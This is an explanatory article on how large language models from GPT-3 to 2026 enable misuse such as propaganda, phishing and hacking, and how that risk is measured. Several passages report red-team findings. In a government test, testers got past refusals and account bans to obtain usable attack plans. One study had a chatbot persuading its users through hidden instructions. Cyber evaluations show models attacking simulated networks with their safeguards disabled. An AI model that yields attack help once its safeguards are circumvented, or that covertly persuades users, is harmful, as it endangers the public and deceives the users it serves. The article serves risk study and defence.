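# Misuse risk across large language models, from GPT-3 to today, and how misuse is monitored

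## What it means for two models to pose comparable misuse risks

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which can then do many tasks described to it in words. The American company OpenAI brought such models to a wide public when it released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, people were warning about fraud, propaganda and hacking, and many of them treated the danger as specific to ChatGPT. Others replied that people could already use GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020, and similar general-purpose models for the same purposes.

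The dispute concerns misuse, meaning the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. It does not cover accidents or harm that a model causes unprompted. Whether the reply is right depends on what "the same risk" means. The phrase has several meanings, and because of how developers build these models and how people access them, two models can pose the same risk in one sense but not in another.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

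A base model is a model trained only to predict text, before developers teach it to follow or refuse instructions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), ten times as many as earlier models of its type. It could translate, answer questions and do three-digit arithmetic without extra training for any of these tasks. A user typed an instruction, often with some worked examples, and the model continued the text in the same pattern.

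Outsiders first got access to GPT-3 in June 2020 through an API, the connection through which other programs send requests to a provider's model. A provider is the organisation that runs a model as a service and can see and cut off its use. OpenAI (2020) gave this control as one reason for not publishing the model, because it could restrict access later if harmful uses appeared. At first it admitted only approved customers and reviewed their applications before launch. By November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, it had dropped the waiting list, and developers in supported countries could sign up and start immediately (OpenAI, 2021).

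A second kind of training came in between. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 further in three steps. First, the contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a separate model to predict those rankings. Finally, the researchers adjusted the language model so that its answers scored higher with the ranking model. They called the result InstructGPT. It had the same architecture as GPT-3, and contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3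 was given examples in the request.

The drop from 85 to 71 matters for misuse because it means that GPT-3 already had some of the ability that instruction training seemed to add, and a patient user could draw it out. Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 could do some unusual tasks, such as summarising computer code, with more careful prompting.

OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, made with the same methods, except that trainers also wrote whole conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. It started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which AIwire (2022) described as trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. In the week of the launch OpenAI also announced another GPT-3.5 model, which VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022) presented as a new member of the GPT-3 family. ChatGPT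 differed from the other models mostly in that it was free to use, offered a conversation in place of a text box for programmers, and was trained to reject inappropriate requests. OpenAI warned at the launch that the model would still sometimes respond to harmful instructions.

People use "ChatGPT" to mean both a chat model and the service around it, which need separate names. A chat model is one that developers have trained further to converse, follow instructions and decline some requests. The service adds accounts, a usage policy (the provider's written rules on what its model may not be used for) and further safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder, such as a trained refusal, an identity check or an account ban. Many services also run classifiers, programs that score a request, an answer or an account for signs of a given kind of misuse. Some customers come through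 an intermediary, a service that passes its own users' requests to the provider's model, so the provider may not see who is asking.

An open-weight model has no single service that every user must go through. Its developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the developer cannot recall the copies and by default does not observe their use. Open-weight models can be base models or chat models. Developers usually release related models under one family name, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen or DeepSeek, and a family may include base and chat models of different sizes.

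### Warnings about one product, and the reply

*Viral ChatGPT spurs concerns about propaganda and hacking risks* (The Star, 2023) reported that by January 2023 critics had warned that email scammers, bots, stalkers and hackers would misuse ChatGPT. *I, Chatbot*, by the security company Recorded Future, also considered spying and sabotage by states, but judged criminals with little technical knowledge the more serious threat in the short term.

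The other view already appeared in some of the same coverage. The Star was covering a new report on propaganda, which dealt with language models in general. Two of the report's six authors had been policy researchers at OpenAI. The security company WithSecure, whose work features in Computer Weekly's *Should we be worried about malicious use of AI language models?*, had studied GPT-3 models. In March 2023, David C and Paul J, two technical directors at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reminded readers in *ChatGPT and large language models* that the underlying technology was much older than the chatbot. They expected phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) to become more convincing and attackers to try techniques new to them. They considered the risk of an unskilled attacker writing highly capable malware to be low. None of these forecasts depended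 on anything specific to ChatGPT.

The forecasts were not new either. Brown and colleagues had written in 2020 that powerful language models could augment any socially harmful activity that relies on generating text, including spam, phishing and misinformation. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), published eight months before ChatGPT, OpenAI reported that it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. Some were advertising dubious medical products, a use the company had not expected to be so common.

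So the reply is well supported when it comes to the kinds of misuse, but it doesn't establish how much harm each model adds. Estimating that requires breaking the risk into its components.

### The parts of misuse risk

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) starts from the observation that misuse risk depends on threat actors' aims and resources and on society's defences, as well as on the model itself. A threat actor is a person or group that tries to use a model or any other tool for harm.

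Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe each type of cyberattack by four quantities: how many threat actors there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, merge the first two and multiply:

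*expected harm per year = attempts × chance of success × harm per success*

This breakdown is still too coarse for comparing models, because the chance of success combines how capable the model is at the task with how often it complies with harmful requests. It also helps to track how easily a threat actor can access the model undetected, which brings the total to five parts.

How many people try to misuse a model depends heavily on convenience. Brown and colleagues monitored forums where people often discussed fraud and malware, and in 2020 they found little experimenting with language models and no successful use. They thought greater ease of use and reliability might change that. They noted that a propaganda bot that writes coherently 99% of the time still needs a person to catch the other 1%. A free chatbot that follows plain instructions makes misuse easier to attempt, so it could lead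 to more attempts even if it were no more capable than earlier models.

**A model's ability varies from task to task.** OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reported that GPT-4, the company's 2023 model, reasoned and wrote code better than GPT-3, but that its cybersecurity abilities were not vastly superior to those of earlier models. Most serious harms also take several steps, and Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of the steps together. If three steps each succeed half the time, the whole attempt works one time in eight. A model that makes one step certain raises this to one in four, and a better model adds nothing further if it helps only with that same step. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that many harms also need equipment or distribution in the physical world, where a model may be of little help.

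Misuse risk depends partly on how often a model complies with harmful requests. OpenAI compared an early version of GPT-4, trained to follow instructions, with the launch version, which had further training against harmful answers. Both used the same underlying model, but the early version gave more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities. Safeguards rarely stop all misuse, however. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), sophisticated attackers get past current safeguards about half the time when they have ten tries.

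*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) treats a safeguard as a delay. Suppose someone can make a certain amount of progress in ten days with an unguarded model. If getting past refusals and bans takes five more days, they reach the same point on day fifteen. If many people give up before then, the safeguard prevents harm even though it doesn't make misuse impossible.

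Misuse risk depends partly on how easily people can use a model unobserved. In 2020, people needed approval to use GPT-3. ChatGPT was open to the public, but OpenAI could read what people typed, and David C and Paul J observed that the operator will likely have a record of an attacker's queries. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no such record. Anterola and colleagues represent these differences with a single multiplier, set at 1 for a public API, lower for restricted access and potentially higher for open weights. The idea is sensible, but the values are illustrative assumptions, and they say their evidence is weakest on this point.

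**How bad the result is** depends more on the victim than on the software, but a model can change the choice of victim. Murray and colleagues call it "target uplift" when AI lets attackers go after larger or better defended organisations. Across their nine attack scenarios, none of the four quantities accounted for most of the added risk. Their estimates came from simulated experts and, for one scenario, from nine human experts, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Still, the finding is a reason not to compare models on ability scores alone.

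### Added harm, uplift and marginal risk

Total harm is the wrong thing to compare, since fraud and hacking existed before language models. Clymer and colleagues estimate the risk with an AI assistant available, estimate it again without the assistant, and subtract. They assume that the number of attempts and the damage per success stay the same in both cases, so that only the chance of success changes. With the best alternative as the point of comparison, this gives:

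*added harm = attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance with the next best tool) × harm per success*

What the formula measures depends on the baseline it subtracts. Uplift is how much more a threat actor achieves with a model than without it. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk for open-weight models by comparison with closed models or older technology such as web search. Murray and colleagues use a baseline of little or no AI use, so their figures estimate uplift. Quoting those figures as the marginal risk of one particular model would overstate that risk.

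In a hypothetical example, fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a year, and each success costs the victim $10,000. With no language model 2% of attempts succeed, with an existing model 5%, and with a new model 6%. The new model's uplift is 40 extra successes over no model, or $400,000. Its marginal risk is 10 extra successes over the existing model, or $100,000. If the new model's provider banned every fraudster and they all moved to the existing model, the bans would prevent at most $100,000 in losses a year. Moving to another model or tool after a refusal or a ban is called displacement.

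If two equally capable models are equally easy to get, each has a marginal risk of zero because the other is available. Each provider could then truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, even though the two models together cause about 40 extra frauds a year. "Others could already do it" is therefore an argument about one provider's decision, and a poor guide to how much the models as a group have affected the level of crime.

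The formula's other weakness is the fixed number of attempts. Clymer and colleagues list this among their assumptions and say that some of these are false. Anterola and colleagues give a more general version, in which all three quantities may change:

*added harm = (attempts × chance × harm, with the model) − (attempts × chance × harm, without it)*

Suppose the new model in the example is so convenient that attempts double to 2,000. It now yields 120 successes, compared with 50 with the old model. The added harm is $700,000 instead of $100,000 because more people are using the new model, even though it is no more capable than it was.

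### Three ways of being comparable

Two models can be comparable in the kinds of misuse they lend themselves to, in their ability at a given harmful task, or in the harm they add. Similarity in kinds of misuse is the easiest standard to meet. OpenAI found that GPT-4 carried the known risks of smaller language models, although it also brought new ones. Equal ability is a stricter standard that models often fail to meet. In April 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded some of its largest jumps yet in cyber ability in two closed models. Equal added harm depends on all five parts, and no one can infer it from similar kinds of misuse and equal ability alone.

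| Pair | Kinds of misuse | Ability | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 through the API in late 2021, and ChatGPT a year later | Largely the same | Somewhat higher for ChatGPT | Depends mainly on how many more people tried |
| GPT-4's early version and its launch version | The same | Much the same underneath | Lower for the launch version, as far as its safeguards hold |
| One model, as a monitored service and as a download | The same | The same | Probably higher for the download |
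| A weak and a strong model, for spam that a stock template does equally well | The same | Different | Close to zero for both |

Even a large difference in ability between two models does not change the harm where an older tool already does the job. The U.S. AI Safety Institute cautions that existing tools may serve some threat actors better than a language model would.

"GPT-3 could already do that" is a claim about kinds of misuse and, on some tasks, about ability. It is a good answer to anyone who thought that taking ChatGPT offline in 2023 would have removed the danger. But it does little to address the worry that millions of people now had a free and obliging version of the same thing, because that worry is about the number of attempts.

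## What GPT-3 could be used for before ChatGPT

The claim that GPT-3 could already do what people feared from ChatGPT depends on a general argument about language models and a handful of experiments, most of which predate ChatGPT. The argument is strong for writing tasks but weaker for others. The experiments show fairly well what GPT-3 could write, but not what effect that writing would have once it reached the public.

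### The argument for shared risk

In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. General skill at producing text serves harmful tasks as well as harmless ones.
2. Models that developers train in similar ways and at similar scale gain similar abilities.
3. Safeguards sit on top of an ability. They limit its use but do not remove it.
4. Therefore, if one general-purpose model can help with a kind of misuse, comparable models can too, and guarding one of them leaves the others available.

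An accounts clerk and a fraudster could use identical words to ask a model for a short, friendly email telling a customer that an invoice is overdue, with a space for a payment link, and both could get the same email. The fraud lies in the sender's false name and the bank account behind the link, neither of which appears in the request. Any training that makes the email clearer or more tactful helps both people. A filter that blocks the fraudster's request would also block the clerk's, unless the provider looks beyond the text, for example at how many such reminders one account has requested.

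A harmful email can have the same text as a harmless one. A request for working malware more often reveals its purpose, and writing malware takes more specialised skill. When they introduced GPT-3, Brown and colleagues argued that many harmful activities are limited by the supply of people who can write well enough, so the potential for misuse grows as the quality of generated text improves.

Whether similarly trained models carry similar misuse risks depends on how alike the models are. GPT-3 was far easier to misuse than its predecessor GPT-2, although OpenAI trained both to predict text. Similar training does support a forecast about access in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, a 2023 report on propaganda: the more organisations build large models, the more likely propagandists are to get hold of one, legitimately or by theft.

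One exception to the claim about safeguards is that a developer can remove some harmful material from the training text, which changes what the model learns. OpenAI admitted in 2022 that it had at first treated GPT-3 as an internal research project and had not filtered toxic text very aggressively. It filtered more for later models, so the claim fits GPT-3 better than it fits some of them.

### Whether readers could spot machine-written news

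The paper that introduced GPT-3 included the first relevant experiment. Brown and colleagues had versions of the model write news articles of about 200 words and asked people in the United States whether a human or a machine had written each one. People correctly identified 86% of the articles from a deliberately bad model, included for comparison, and 52% of those from the full GPT-3. Guessing would give 50%. The figure for GPT-3 was also 52% in a further test with articles of about 500 words.

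The smaller versions matter more for risk shared across models. People identified articles from the smallest GPT-3 model 76% of the time, but those from a 13-billion-parameter version, less than a tenth the size of the full model, only 55% of the time. A rival developer would not have had to match the full GPT-3 to produce short news items that most readers could not identify as machine-written.

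Later work extended the result to social media. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment in which Spitale and colleagues showed true and false tweets to 697 people in five countries. The participants could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real users. They were also slightly worse at spotting false tweets when GPT-3 had written them, scoring 0.89 against 0.92 for tweets by humans. That difference is small, and the more important result is probably that GPT-3's false tweets were no easier to spot than those by humans.

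Neither experiment measured persuasion. A reader can take an article for human work and still not believe it, or believe it and not care.

### Extremist text and the warning about copies

OpenAI also gave outside researchers access to GPT-3 so that they could look for dangers. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), two of these researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, compared its ability to produce extremist text with that of GPT-2, which their centre had tested a year earlier. The centre had to train GPT-2 on mass killers' manifestos for 10 to 12 hours to make it imitate them, and afterwards everything it wrote sounded like a manifesto. GPT-3 needed only a few examples in the request. It could then continue a forum discussion in several voices, answer questions in line with a conspiracy theory, or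 write understandable Russian, though with more grammatical mistakes than in English. The researchers used only first or second attempts to avoid picking out the best results.

"The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models" (2020) judged OpenAI's precautions to be strong, but warned that extremists could use an unregulated copy of GPT-3, running without filters, with little experimentation. This was a warning about the future, since running a model of that size in 2020 still took the computing resources of a large company. It is still an early statement of the shared-risk argument, because OpenAI's precautions could protect only OpenAI's copy.

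McGuffie and Newhouse assessed the text themselves by comparing it with four features that earlier research had linked to radicalisation, such as building a strong group identity. This did not show that the text would radicalise anyone, and they recommended a survey to find out whether people would believe it. They also acknowledged that extremists, who are habitually distrustful, might be suspicious of synthetic text, and that researchers still did not know how far online material contributes to violence.

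### Propaganda in front of readers

For *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published in May 2021, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested GPT-3 on six tasks from disinformation campaigns and showed its messages to members of the public. The model did best at the simplest task, writing many short, varied messages on a single theme, where it needed little human help. It was good at turning a headline into a story and reasonably good at rewriting news with a new slant, although the researchers called that part of their study small. It easily copied the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory, but the researchers could not tell how potential followers would react. Within minutes, a person working with the model could produce credible messages aimed at particular religious or ethnic groups.

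The last task was persuasion. According to IFLScience's *AI writes false news remarkably well with little human input*, the researchers surveyed 1,171 Americans, who found GPT-3's statements at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time. CSET reported that the share of people who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages against them. GPT-3 wrote the messages but people selected them, so the result measures what GPT-3 and people can do together. It also comes from a survey in which the researchers gave respondents the messages to read.

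The researchers considered their results a low estimate of what a determined government could do. They also saw them as evidence that automated disinformation was plausible, though not inevitable. They did not expect the model to replace propagandists. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quoted their view that no existing system could take over all the work of Russia's Internet Research Agency, which had employed hundreds of people to influence the 2016 US election. They saw scale as the model's advantage, since operators could try out many versions of a message.

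Goldstein, Chao and colleagues ran a larger experiment in December 2021, eleven months before ChatGPT's release, and published the results in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They started with six real articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with Iran or Russia. For each article's topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects as style examples. GPT-3 wrote three new articles per topic, 18 in all. The researchers then asked 8,221 US adults how much they agreed with the main points, such as the claim that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had hit civilians. Each person answered on four topics without reading anything and on two after reading an article.

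| What people had read | Share who agreed with the main point |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from requests with better-written English | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |

GPT-3 on its own was almost as persuasive as the propagandists. When a person either improved the prompt or discarded failed outputs, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Goldstein and colleagues report that with both a better prompt and the best of the three articles on each topic, agreement rose to 52.7%, above the original propaganda. This last figure probably overstates how persuasive GPT-3 would be in practice. They chose the best articles by their effect on respondents, which a propagandist could learn only by testing them first, and some of those articles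 will have scored highest by luck.

This is the most useful of the early experiments for the dispute over ChatGPT, because it compares GPT-3 with what propagandists already had. It supports the view that the ability to generate propaganda predated ChatGPT. It also suggests that the marginal risk per article was modest, since the human-written version did just as well and the savings would be in time and wages. But the setting was artificial, because respondents read a single article at a survey company's request, with no competing news and no fake accounts to spread it. The original propaganda was also a weak comparison in some respects, since only 38.7% of its readers found it trustworthy.

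### Phishing and harassment

Fraud got less attention from academics at this stage. It was the starting point for *Creatively malicious prompt engineering* (Patel and Sattler, 2023), a WithSecure study published in January 2023, when ChatGPT was already in the news. Patel told CyberWire's *Research Saturday 2.25.23* (2023) that he got access to GPT-3 about a month before ChatGPT appeared and realised that everyone would probably soon have cheap or free access.

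Patel and Sattler used GPT-3 through an online word processor. They tried seven kinds of content or technique, including phishing emails, harassment, messages that lend credibility to a scam, imitation of a person's writing style, and fake news about events after the model's training. The model did nearly everything they asked. They concluded that GPT-3 would be most valuable to criminals who lack skilled writers or do not know their targets' culture.

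ChatGPT came out while Patel and Sattler were working. They looked at it briefly, found its interface unsuitable and ran no experiments with it. They noted that its safety filters were much stricter than those in the word processor they used, although both products relied on OpenAI's models. Someone who wanted to write phishing emails in December 2022 may therefore have had an easier time with the older, less well-known word processor. This is some evidence against treating ChatGPT as the uniquely dangerous product of that winter, though it comes from a brief look at one point in time, and Patel and Sattler expected the filters to change.

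By then, "GPT-3" also referred to more than one model. The model in the word processor was trained on data collected in June 2021, so it cannot have been the model that Brown and colleagues described in 2020. The study shows what a GPT-3 product could do shortly before and after ChatGPT's launch, but it is weaker evidence about the original base model.

Patel and Sattler did not send their emails to anyone. They judged the quality themselves, without comparing the emails with phishing emails written by humans. A real campaign also needs a convincing sender address, logos, and a malicious file or website, which they assumed the attacker would supply. Their method could not measure how many more victims such an attacker would catch with GPT-3 than with an old template.

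### A real campaign

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) later studied an actual Russian influence operation that used DC Weekly, a website posing as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 the site mostly copied articles from other outlets word for word. From 20 September its articles had new wording, and one carried a note, evidently left in by mistake, that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. The model generated this note too, so it could be wrong about the GPT version.

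Wack and colleagues compared the site before and after the change. Daily output rose to 2.4 times the level of the site's busier period without AI, and the articles covered a wider range of topics. The researchers then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from both periods. The AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones, and readers found the site equally credible.

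This evidence comes closer to showing a real-world effect than any of the experiments, and it matches CSET's expectation of more volume with no loss of quality. But Wack and colleagues acknowledge that other things may have changed inside the operation at the same time. They measured the operation's actual output but tested persuasion only in a survey, so no one knows whether the extra articles changed the minds of any of the site's own readers.

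### Persuasion by 2026

Since then, models have become much better at persuasion, and researchers have moved from testing articles to testing conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy issues. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI systems moved people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters and 8.2 points further than ordinary people. In a separate test, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, a conversation with an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional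 fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When an AI was limited to human length and speed, it only tied with the debaters, who by then had practised against it. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, which is useful to a propagandist.

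The effects faded, however. Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. It was still detectable, while the human persuaders' effect was not. The difference in donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

People also have to have a conversation with a chatbot before it can persuade them. To test persuasion during everyday use, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday purposes. For eight weeks, some used a version with hidden instructions to argue, when relevant, against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. Others used an ordinary version and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.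 The hidden persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, although a finer scale of attitudes showed a small shift. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

The hidden version failed mainly because basic income often didn't come up. Velez and colleagues had chosen a topic that comes up easily, paid people to use the chatbot, and eventually added news stories and suggested questions about the economy. Even so, 40% of the people with the persuasive version never had a conversation in which basic income came up. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that chatbots pose to democracies. This also applies to the GPT-3 experiments, because both CSET and Goldstein and colleagues chose what their respondents read.

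Velez and colleagues tested only one kind of misuse, in which whoever runs the chatbot manipulates its users. A propagandist with an ordinary account on someone else's service would have to approach people elsewhere, such as on messaging apps or social media, and keep them talking. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations already do this. They also point out that the conversations in their own studies lasted a median of 14 minutes, which would be hard to achieve with people who aren't paid to take part.

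These results cannot be compared directly with those for GPT-3. Goldstein and colleagues counted how many people agreed with a statement, often on an unfamiliar subject, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured average movement on a scale. The smaller figure in 2026 (13 scale points, against 19 percentage points in 2021) therefore does not mean that models became less persuasive. Comparing the models with humans is more informative. GPT-3 roughly matched the articles of working propagandists, and today's models beat champion debaters in text. The kind of misuse is the same as in 2021, but saying that GPT-3 could "already" do this now understates the difference in ability.

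### What OpenAI saw on its own service

None of the early experiments involved people who wanted to do harm. In 2020, Brown and colleagues looked for such people on forums about fraud and malware, and found that talk of misusing language models rose and fell with media coverage. They also consulted professional analysts about the most capable groups, such as those working for states. The analysts saw no change in these groups' operations and thought that language models might not be worth a large investment, because no one had convincingly shown that they were better than existing ways of producing text.

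OpenAI's own records, however, showed that by March 2022 the company had stopped hundreds of actors who were using GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than influence operations. Both findings can be true because forums and company records capture different people. Someone who advertises a dubious medical product, for example, has no need to discuss it on a hacking forum.

OpenAI had designed its rules and detection around the risks that it and outside researchers expected, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its model for writing computer code. Its first risk assessments had given influence operations more prominence than some of the misuse it later found, such as the medical spam and people using the model to role-play racist fantasies. Such misuse was also largely missing from the published experiments. Among those described here, only Patel and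 Sattler's, which came later, included anything close to spam advertising.

Earlier influence operations had relied on people writing long misleading articles. OpenAI expected GPT-3 to be misused in the same way, so it limited how much text the model could produce at a time. It then ran a pilot study of longer output and found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke its rules. The company came to believe that short posts boosting misleading content written elsewhere might be the greater risk. This fits CSET's finding that GPT-3 was best at writing short messages, which a length limit would hardly affect.

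OpenAI's account is good evidence that people tried to misuse a general-purpose model well before ChatGPT, often for more commercial and mundane purposes than earlier warnings had described. But it is weak evidence of how much harm they did, because the company gave no figure more exact than "hundreds", could count only the people it caught, and did not estimate what they had achieved before it stopped them. OpenAI said the social impact of its models was very hard to measure, and conceded that it had been slower to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them.

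## How far models differ in ability and safeguards

Most early experiments tested only GPT-3, so they could not show whether comparable models carry comparable risks. By 2026, government bodies, companies and industry groups had run a number of tests that gave several models similar tasks. The results seem at first to conflict. In one test, four rival chatbots all produced usable plans for an attack. In another, one model succeeded every time, while a slightly older model from the same developer never did.

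Much of the conflict between test results comes from differences in task difficulty, since models look alike on any task that all of them can do. The tests also measure different parts of misuse risk. Some measure what a model can do with its safeguards off, others measure how often it gives a harmful answer, and few do both.

### Attack plans from four chatbots

The most direct support for shared risk comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a covert test in spring 2026 of the four most used generative AI platforms: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. With advice from experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. Its staff then sent prompts and checked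 the answers through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

All four platforms produced detailed information that GAO judged usable for an attack, each in less than 12 hours. In every case, safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended the account, but GAO overcame them every time with techniques it describes as common.

GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the platforms put it together into a workable plan within hours instead of weeks or months. The test seems to support only half of this claim about uplift, because GAO timed the platforms but apparently had nobody plan the same attacks without AI.

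Officials from the companies behind the platforms (Anthropic, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google) generally told GAO that they would continue to improve safety.

The test cannot rank the platforms. GAO labels them A to D without naming them, and it tested each on only one scenario. Two platforms shared a scenario, but a single test of each can't show whether the safeguard was weak or the tester was skilled or lucky, and GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. A ranking would require testing every platform on both scenarios several times, with different testers and the same time limit.

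A test that every platform fails also hides how much their safeguards differ. A platform whose safeguards failed after twenty minutes would get the same result as one whose safeguards lasted eleven hours. If a safeguard is a delay, as Clymer and colleagues treat it, a comparison should above all report how long each platform's safeguards lasted.

Still, four companies that build and safeguard their models separately ended up with the same weakness, as would be expected if the shared-risk argument is right. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that any one of these products is uniquely dangerous.

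### Hacking tests that separate the models

GAO's scenarios mainly required a model to gather and organise existing knowledge. Hacking can be much harder, and the gaps between models are wider in that area. AISI measures these gaps with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack on its own. To succeed, the model must plan, link many steps and recover when one fails.

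One range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did the same, also in 3 of 10, and a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to a single model family. So far, this again suggests that the risk is shared across developers, since two rivals reached a similar level at nearly the same time.

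AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike in earlier ranges, AISI left no deliberate way in, and experts reviewed the security design. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that the two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never solved it.

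Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of about $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, at a median cost of $429, and an unrelated fault cut a twelfth run short. Both models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

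The conditions favoured the attacker in some ways. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though it didn't give them login details. The error presumably helped GPT-5.6 Sol too, so it doesn't explain why that model failed. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have got in with more time or different prompting.

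The security company Irregular compared two of the same models on other tests and found a large but less absolute difference. Its FrontierCyber test consists of tasks on real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The percentages in this table come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy (AISI) | No attempt succeeded | Every completed run succeeded |
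| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | None solved | None solved |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

The gap looks total on Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra looks two to four times as good on most of Irregular's tests, and no gap is visible on the elite tasks. These results are compatible. Because the chances of success at each step multiply, a moderate improvement at every step can make a long attack much more likely to succeed. For example, a hypothetical model that gets each of 20 steps right 80% of the time would finish the attack about once in 87 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish about four times in five.

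GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from the same developer and model family and are only months apart. If even these two can differ so much, sharing a developer and family is weak evidence that two models are comparable. The shared-risk argument holds only when both models can do the harmful task.

These results do not measure what an ordinary customer could achieve, because the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, as the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on riskier cybersecurity help. The company offers a more permissive version only to approved security users, whom it also monitors. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless advised organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the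 UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

### Chinese models in American and British tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the U.S. AI Safety Institute until June 2025, compares Chinese models with American ones. Its evaluations matter for the risks that countries share because most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so users can remove their safeguards.

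In an early evaluation, CAISI found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In November 2025 CAISI tested a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes it as the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

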